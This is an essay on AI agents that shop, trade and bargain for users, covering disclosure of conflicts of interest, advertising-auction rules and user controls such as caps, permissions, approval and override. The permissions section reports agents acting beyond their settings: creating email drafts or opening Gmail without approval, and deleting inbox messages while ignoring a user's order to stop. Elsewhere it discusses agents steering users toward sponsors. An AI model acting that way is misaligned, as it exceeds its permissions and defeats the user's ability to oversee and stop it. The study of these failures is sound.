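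Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected their advice to be discounted, as in Ottaviani's model of advice. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found support for both explanations in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. A smaller group of advisers moderated their advice instead.

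A warning is also hard to use because people cannot easily ignore a number they have seen. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students saw a figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low before estimating quantities such as the population of the United States. Telling them that someone had chosen the figure to push their answer up or down did not significantly change its influence.

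Disclosure can even make people more likely to follow bad advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two dice with different prizes. One die was worth more than twice as much on average, but some advisers would get a prize only if the chooser took the worse one. Of the people whose advisers recommended the worse die, 52 per cent took it when they did not know about the conflict of interest and 81 per cent when the adviser disclosed it. Disclosure made people trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing might look like an accusation.

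The pressure was weaker when people learned about the conflict from someone else, decided in private or had time to think. It may also be weaker with software, since few shoppers worry about offending an app. Software does not feel guilt, but its designers might feel freer to favour a sponsor after publishing a notice. The main risk that carries over to software is that a provider that expects users to discount its agent's recommendations may make the agent steer users more strongly.

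#### When disclosure helps

Other researchers have found that disclosing a conflict of interest reduces bias when people receive feedback on past advice, when advisers can build a reputation, or when clients can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. In one of them, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the right answer, and the feedback often showed that their advice had fallen outside it. In another, when a client asked for a penalty, the experimenters automatically punished the adviser if the adviser had lied.

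Disclosure should work best where users can quickly check an agent's choice, as with a hotel price, and worst where good luck can hide a bad choice, as with an investment portfolio.

A second opinion can help, but Loewenstein and colleagues found that people used it properly only when they received both opinions at the same time, they knew which of the two advisers had a conflict of interest, and the biased advice was clearly biased. An agent could show an independent recommendation beside its own, though few providers that earn commissions would want to do this.

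In theory, competition could force providers to disclose without any legal duty. Suppose five providers each sell one agent, the agents have quality ratings from 1 to 5, and customers assume that any agent without a published rating is as good as the average unpublished one. The providers of the agents rated 4 and 5 gain by publishing. The average of the other three is then 2, so the provider of the agent rated 3 publishes too, and this continues until only the provider of the worst agent is silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, found that this process fails in the laboratory because people are not suspicious enough of silence. Providers of poor agents can then gain by not publishing.

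This is a reason to require disclosure of quality, but it does not mean that requiring advisers to disclose conflicts of interest will improve their advice. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy conclude from another coin-jar experiment that requiring such disclosure can make advice worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition among agents is less likely to protect clients who cannot recognise good service.

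Loewenstein and colleagues also note earlier research finding that health and safety warnings helped mostly by changing what companies did, rather than what consumers did. A food company that must publish how much salt it uses may use less, even if few people read the label. A provider that must publish its commissions might similarly drop the most embarrassing ones, but only if journalists, rivals or regulators would notice them.

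#### Telling other people that they face an agent

Disclosure may also affect how other people treat an agent's user. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), 2,905 people played five two-player games of trust, fairness, cooperation and coordination for real money. ChatGPT sometimes decided for one player, who still received the payoff.

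Players who knew they faced ChatGPT were less generous, trusting and cooperative than those who knew they faced a person, and they coordinated less well. The average expected payoff was 4.74, about 6 per cent lower than the 5.06 with a human partner. The loss ranged from 3 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma to 10 per cent in a game about dividing money. Players who did not know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT behaved about as well as those who knew they faced a person.

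People delegated 42 per cent of decisions when they could do so secretly, compared with 38 per cent when they could not. Letting users tell the software about their personalities did not remove the loss. An agent that tells a human seller it is software could therefore get its user a worse deal than one that passes for a person.

That does not settle whether sellers should be told. Someone who would have acted differently had she known may reasonably object to not being told. People may also become more comfortable with agents, although prior experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the loss in this experiment. The games were brief and anonymous, whereas a seller who wants repeat business has a reason to treat an agent's user well.

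### Disclosure rules for advertising auctions

Advertisers have stronger rights to information in the European Union than in the United States. Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has imposed duties on large platforms the European Commission designated as gatekeepers, including Google, Meta and Amazon for their advertising services. Under Article 5(9), an advertiser can ask for free daily information about each ad she places. The gatekeeper must tell her the price and fees she paid, what the website showing the ad received, and how these amounts were calculated. If the website does not agree to share its figure, she gets a daily average instead.

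Fee disclosure reveals charges that an ordinary dashboard does not show. In the earlier example of two ad exchanges, the advertiser would see how much of her payment the platform's exchange kept, but not that a rival exchange charged half as much. Fee information is also less useful for ads on a platform's own search pages, where no outside website receives a share.

Article 6(8) also gives advertisers free access to the gatekeeper's tools for measuring performance and to the data they need to check their ads independently. The data must work with the advertisers' own measurement tools. This could help a large advertiser, or a company that works for many small ones, test whether the sales credited to ads would have happened without them. A small shop would still have too few customers to get a clear answer by itself. Neither article requires the platform to tell the shop's owner what her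 last dollar of advertising earned.

#### The US judgment against Google

In August 2024, a federal court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in text ads on search pages. Google's surveys showed that advertisers noticed rising prices but did not realise Google was causing them, according to PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*.

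The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment*, entered on 5 December 2025, requires Google to report periodically on changes to its auction for search text ads. The reports go to the enforcers and to a technical committee that assists them. For each change that meets certain criteria, Google must include its public disclosure or explain why none is necessary. The enforcers may challenge a disclosure they consider inadequate. Google need not reveal trade secrets or report experiments, but it must disclose changes to the auction that result from those experiments.

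These duties did not take full effect immediately. Under the judgment, once the court appointed the committee, the enforcers would propose which changes Google must report and how often. Badini's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* describes the decision as a six-year framework.

Suppose Google raised a reserve price from $1.00 to $1.50 a click. A shop with no close rival for a search would pay 50 per cent more. Its owner could learn from a public notice that the auction had changed and that the increase was not necessarily due to new competitors. She could then lower her target spending or try another platform. She would not learn from the notice how much of her bill came from the change, and if she uses an autobidder, she may not know which searches the change affected.

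The US District Court for the District of Columbia refused to make Google give advertisers more detailed data about individual searches, because the enforcers had not shown that this would promote competition. Its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that it rejected a proposal to share advertising data for a similar lack of evidence. The test is sensible in an antitrust case, where the remedy has to restore competition. But data can help advertisers set better targets without helping rival search engines, so advertisers' right to see the data may need a different legal basis.

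Both sides have appealed. In July 2026, the enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google argued in October for overturning the finding. If Google succeeds, the disclosure duty will probably end too.

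The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google has also told the trial court that the enforcers are demanding measures beyond the court's remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### Outside audits and published comparisons

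An auditor can repeat a test often enough to distinguish steering from chance. If a commission raised the probability that an agent books a certain hotel from 20 to 30 per cent, an auditor would need about 290 bookings with the commission and 290 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance. A family that books five hotels a year could never make that many bookings. Detecting steering as strong as in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues would take only about 22 trials in each group.

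If the provider cooperates, an auditor can send the agent identical requests and change only the commission. This separates the effect of the conflict of interest from the agent's other mistakes. An outsider can pose as an ordinary customer and compare the agent's purchases with the best offers available, but will find it harder to tell why the agent chose badly. Tests by outsiders are still useful because a provider could treat known auditors better than its other users.

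Auditors may also have conflicts of interest. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that accounting firms sold lucrative consulting services to Enron and WorldCom while auditing their accounts, and that credit-rating agencies were hired by the companies whose bonds they rated. A provider that could choose and dismiss its auditor would have similar influence over its auditor. A regulator could reduce this influence by assigning auditors and paying them from fees charged to providers.

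Published comparisons can reach users who would never read an audit. For robo-advisers, the quickest method is to compare portfolios rather than returns, because luck takes decades to average out of returns. A consumer organisation could give every service the details of the same ten fictional savers, then publish all the fees and the proportion of each saver's money that the service would put in shares and cash. Users could see within a day if a service put nearly 30 per cent of a cautious saver's money in cash, as Schwab did.

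A comparison of shopping agents can use requests with one best answer, as Li and colleagues did in simulated marketplaces. The results need to state the model's version and how much it reasons before acting, since both made a large difference in those tests. A rating based on long reasoning would mislead users if the provider set the agent to reason briefly to save money.

A provider may also train its agent to do well on a published test. As in the hiring model, this does no harm if the only way to score better is to serve users better. Testers can publish the qualities they measure, such as price paid and unwanted extras avoided, while keeping the tasks secret and replacing them often. They should also choose the accounts and tasks themselves, to prevent a provider from showing only flattering accounts, as Hedgeable did.

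Ratings work less well where users want different things. An agent that always finds the cheapest suitable laptop may still choose badly for someone who cannot easily explain what she likes. A tester could interview people, let the agents choose for them, and then ask them to compare the results with the options the agents rejected. This would measure more directly how well the choices suit each person, but it would cost much more than an automated test and would need repeating whenever a new model changed the agents' behaviour.

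## Limits, approvals and overrides

A published comparison can help someone choose a good agent, but even a good agent will sometimes do things the user doesn't want. The user can limit the damage in advance or step in when something goes wrong. The table lists the main ways to do this, roughly in order of the effort they take.

| Control | What the user has to do | Losses it can stop | Losses it leaves |
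|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap or separate account | Choose an amount once | Very large or runaway spending | Bad choices that cost less than the cap |
| Permissions | Choose which kinds of action the agent may take | Actions of a kind she never wants | Bad choices of a permitted kind |
| Period for veto | Look at pending actions if she wishes | Mistakes she spots in time | Mistakes she misses |
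| Approval of each action | Answer yes or no every time | Mistakes she can recognise from the request | Mistakes she approves |
| Override | Work out a better action and substitute it | Mistakes she knows how to correct | Mistakes she adds herself |
| Switching off | Do the work herself from then on | All future losses from the agent | Past losses, and the benefits she gives up |

A conflict of interest can get past most of these controls. If a commission leads an agent to book a hotel that costs $25 more than an equally good one, the price is below the cap, the user has permitted hotel bookings, and the request for approval looks normal.

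### What a spending cap does

Suppose a household keeps $5,000 in an account that its shopping agent can use. Each year the agent buys 90 small items for $30 each and nine large ones for $150 each. It overpays by $3 on each small item and $15 on each large one.

| Cap per purchase | Most the household can lose on one purchase | Overpayment per year | Wanted purchases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $405 | 0 |
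| $200 | $200 | $405 | 0 |
| $50 | $50 | $270 | 9 |

The agent wastes a tenth of what it spends in every row. The $200 cap greatly reduces the harm from the worst possible purchase but saves nothing on ordinary ones. The $50 cap reduces overpayment only because the household can no longer buy large items through the agent.

A cap on each purchase doesn't limit the number of purchases, so an agent stuck in a loop could empty the account in 25 purchases of $200. A separate account with a small balance, like the one Robinhood requires for outside agents, limits total spending.

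In the standard model of delegation, a cap also improves the average result because the user knows the agent's bias. To get the same benefit here, the household would need to know the best price of every item.

### Permissions

The right permissions differ between users. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for someone who never wants to share those details.

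Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions. The designers mostly wanted to save users effort, to give rules a precise meaning, or to enforce them without relying on another AI model's judgment. No system fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

The researchers also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These tended either to ask for approval repeatedly or to leave the decision to an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control. Claude created an email draft without asking even when set to "Needs approval", and the only way to prevent this was to cut off its access to the email tool. Users of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, could not withdraw a session's access to a folder within the app. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for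 its remote browser and opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed permission to open it.

Companies change these products often, so some of the details may already be out of date. A setting that does less than its name suggests can be worse than no setting, because a user who thinks the agent will ask before acting has less reason to watch it.

Written instructions give even weaker protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. An off switch therefore has to work even if the agent ignores instructions, for example by cutting the agent's connection to the account.

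### Approval and veto

Approval and veto differ in what happens when the user does nothing. If a traveller has to approve a hotel booking and misses the message, she may lose the room. If she instead has an hour to veto it, the agent books the room unless she objects. A veto period suits time-sensitive actions that are usually right, while approval is safer for rare actions that could do lasting harm.

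*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that users care whether they can undo an action. How closely they watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or busy they were. A free cancellation period lets a tired user review a booking the next morning and still cancel it.

#### Who blocks unwanted actions

Yan tested whether people do better approving every action or setting rules in advance. The study's 113 US participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and other errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

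One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
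|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate for unrequested actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Approval rate for $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approval rate for $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |

The group that wrote its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. It chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working, and then it usually approved the agent's requests. Participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements. Almost any sensible spending cap would also have allowed the insurance and the lounge.

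Approving an unrequested action is not always a mistake, since some people may have been glad to have the insurance. At least 84 per cent of each group approved a phone call to confirm the flight. The participants had no money at stake. After correction for multiple tests, only the difference between the rule-writers and those who approved every action remained statistically reliable. Yan compared the three designs as wholes, so the study does not show why the rule-writers approved more.

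#### When approval becomes a habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in real use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, users approve 97 per cent of requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. To find out whether people read the requests, Anthropic had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

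The testers refused the commands 13.6 per cent of the time. Their refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the reviewer missed, so using both would have raised the proportion blocked by less than one percentage point.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work without interruption. Its reviewer looks for destructive or insecure actions, which are easier to define than a poor choice of hotel. A similar reviewer might not stop a shopping agent from favouring its provider's partners.

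Users paid more attention to larger decisions. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections probably came from users who had changed their minds or wanted something slightly different, but that is a good reason to ask before work begins. A shopping agent could show its user which hotels it plans to compare and what it will look for, then skip most of the later questions.

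Experienced users seem to move towards this kind of supervision on their own. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent act without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and in more than 40 per cent after about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Programmers can inspect and test the agent's work, so they have a better chance of knowing when to interrupt than someone booking a hotel, who may not notice that the agent has overlooked the best one.

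#### When a check is worth making

Suppose a fraction q of an agent's requests would do harm, each harmful action would cost the user L, and she recognises a harmful request with probability d. If reading a request costs her c in time, it is worth reading when

qdL > c

Suppose one request in 500 is harmful and would cost the user $200 if approved, and her time is worth $30 an hour. Spending ten seconds reading a request then costs her about 8 cents. If she catches 17 per cent of harmful requests, as the testers did early on, reading saves her about 7 cents per request. If she catches 5 per cent, it saves her only 2 cents. In both cases she would do better to approve everything, or to stop using the agent if its mistakes cost more than it saves her.

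If the agent asked her to approve only the riskiest tenth of its actions, and these included all the harmful ones, reading each request would save 68 cents at the 17 per cent rate. She might also read the requests more carefully because there would be fewer of them. Asking her less often can therefore protect her better, but only if something other than her own judgment can identify the risky actions.

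### Advice, coaching and delegation in a bargaining game

People often prefer to keep the final decision, even when an agent would decide better. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 243 people who bargained in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours and a private value for each colour. Players took turns proposing swaps, such as seven red chips for three green ones. The other two privately accepted or declined, and if both accepted, the computer chose one of them at random to trade. Each game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on how much their chips gained in value.

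Everyone played three games in random order, with a different kind of help available in each:

- An adviser recommended an action, which the player could accept or change.
- A coach commented on an action that the player had already drafted.
- A delegate chose an action and carried it out, and the player could not change or veto it.

All three used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could decide on every turn whether to use it, and the other players could not see whether they had.

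The researchers compared the results with those of 72 groups from an earlier study who had played without AI. Those groups achieved 53.7 per cent of the largest possible gain. In simulated games played only by the AI agents, the agents achieved 59.5 per cent.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who preferred it for future games | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in the group's share of the largest possible gain | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |
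| p-value | 0.888 | 0.506 | 0.033 |
| p-value corrected for multiple tests | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| Average joint gain from accepted trades proposed with AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Average joint gain from accepted trades proposed without AI | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

The remaining 21 per cent of players wanted no AI at all. Only the delegate seemed to raise the group's gain, which was about a sixth higher than in groups without AI. Making three comparisons increases the chance of getting a low p-value by luck, so the p-values need correcting. After correction, the result is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard of evidence. The comparison with an earlier study could also reflect differences between the two sets of players.

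#### Did users spoil good proposals?

Zhu and colleagues argue that people diluted the AI's proposals whenever they could. Players who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29 per cent of the time, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. After hearing from the coach, players changed only 31 per cent of their own proposals. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their original answer 96 per cent of the time.

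This explains only part of the delegate's advantage. Accepted trades proposed with the adviser's help were almost as valuable as the delegate's and about as numerous (158 compared with 160). Most of the difference in value per trade came from proposals that players made without AI, which produced gains of 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in adviser games.

The delegate may have improved these trades by showing the other players that bolder swaps could benefit everyone. Players who had the delegate available but never used it for proposals gained 21.6 per cent more than players in the earlier study, and slightly more than those who used it. But the p-value for the 21.6 per cent gain was 0.054, or 0.16 after correction. These players had also chosen to bargain for themselves, so they may have been better at it. Players who ignored the adviser gained nothing, although their opponents' AI proposals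 were about as good. Zhu and colleagues therefore think that at least part of the gain reflects which players chose to bargain for themselves.

The players also didn't know when they were facing an AI. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, people cooperated less when they knew they faced ChatGPT, so everyone might gain less if people used delegates openly.

Response times gave the delegate another advantage. The model took about 11 of the 60 seconds that players had for each turn. This left players less time to think when they used the adviser or the coach, whereas the delegate acted for them.

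Preferring the adviser was not necessarily a mistake. The researchers deliberately did not tell players how good the AI was, and its benefit to any one player was small and statistically uncertain. A good proposal also benefits the other side, so a player who looks only at her own results has less reason to delegate than the group as a whole does.

Zhu and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by letting the delegate act unless the user vetoes its proposal within a set time. They did not test this, and they warn that users who felt they had to check every proposal would lose much of the benefit.

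### What traders did with the right to override

Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, measured the cost of overriding more directly. In their online experiment at the University of Pisa, 409 people, mostly students, traded three made-up shares three times a day for three weeks. A share that had just risen was more likely to rise again, so the best plan was usually to keep or buy shares that had gone up and sell those that had gone down, which is the opposite of what investors who show the disposition effect do.

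Participants traded alone for one week and with an algorithm for another, then chose whether to use the algorithm in the third week. An active version of the algorithm followed the best plan in every second trading round, while a passive version made no trades in those rounds. Only some participants could override the algorithm.

The researchers scored each person's trading from −1 for always doing the opposite of the best plan to +1 for always following it. People trading alone in the first week averaged 0.019, little better than someone who never traded. The table shows first-week scores for people who had an algorithm and the proportion who later chose to keep it. The last column is a rough estimate of the average score for everyone offered each version, assuming those who declined it would score 0.019.

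| Algorithm | Score with it | Chose to use it | Estimated average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, no override | 0.554 | 39.6% | 0.23 |
| Active, with override | 0.320 | 43.4% | 0.15 |
| Passive, no override | 0.132 | 27.4% | 0.05 |
| Passive, with override | 0.166 | 37.0% | 0.07 |

The right to override increased take-up of both the active and the passive algorithm. For the active algorithm, the increase was too small to make up for the worse trading. About 70 per cent of people would have had to adopt it for the average outcome to match that of the version without overrides. Overriding the passive algorithm did no measurable harm, so the higher take-up was a gain.

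Participants overrode 21.9 per cent of the active algorithm's decisions, which they should have left alone, but only 12.0 per cent of the passive algorithm's, which they could often have improved. Their mistake is easy to understand, since even the best plan was right only about 55 per cent of the time, so they saw many good decisions turn out badly.

*Fostering the adoption of robo-advisors* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2021), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that people more prone to the disposition effect were less likely to adopt an algorithm. It also found no clear sign that using one improved the decisions people made for themselves.

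#### Small adjustments

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its results, even slightly. A provider might therefore let users make small changes but not large ones.

The earlier example of a wrong risk score shows how little a limited adjustment could cost. The client's best portfolio had 49 per cent in shares. If the robo-adviser lets her change that share by up to 10 percentage points, she loses at most the equivalent of 0.05 per cent a year, or about $51 on $100,000. If she refuses the service because she can't adjust the portfolio and leaves everything in treasury bills, she loses the equivalent of 1.22 per cent a year, or $1,220. A limited adjustment would be worth offering even if it persuaded only one client in 20 to join and every other client used it as badly as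 possible.

The French savers in Bianchi and Brière's study lost little by keeping full control, but they only had to return to a target they had already chosen. The Pisa traders had to judge a new recommendation each time.

### When the user knows something the agent does not

In the Pisa experiment, the algorithm had all the relevant information. Users often have information that an agent lacks, and in those cases an override can improve the decision.

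Suppose a rental site's software sets the price of a woman's flat at $100 a night, based on prices across the city. She knows that a nearby college holds its graduation over ten nights, when she could charge $160. Overriding the price on those nights earns her an extra $600. But she also thinks her flat is nicer than most, so she charges $120 on 200 ordinary nights. If this costs her an average of $4 a night because the flat is empty more often, she loses $800 and ends up $200 worse off overall.

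With these gains and losses, overriding leaves her better off on average only if more than one override in 16 rests on something she really knows, and here only one in 21 does. She would do best to keep the right to override but use it only when she can name a fact the software has missed.

She may also know her own costs better. Suppose each night's stay costs her $70 in cleaning and effort.

| Price per night | Nights booked in a month | Revenue | Owner's profit |
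|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20 | $2,000 | $600 |
| $120 | 15 | $1,800 | $750 |

A site that takes a percentage of revenue earns more at $100, but she earns more at $120. An analyst who judged her override by revenue would count it as a $200 mistake, even though it left her $150 better off.

The bargaining experiment may have a similar limitation. Zhu and colleagues note that the smaller, more even trades people favoured can build trust between people who will deal with each other again. Their players were anonymous and would not deal with each other again, so the measured gains did not include this benefit. A shopkeeper who bargains with the same supplier every month might have good reason to soften an agent's offer.

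The software could also let the user enter the missing facts instead of overriding its answer. If the owner could enter the graduation dates and her $70 cost, the software could raise the price on graduation nights and leave the other prices unchanged. She would have to trust the company running the site to use these figures for her benefit, because it could also use her costs to work out how little it could leave her with before she stopped renting out the flat.
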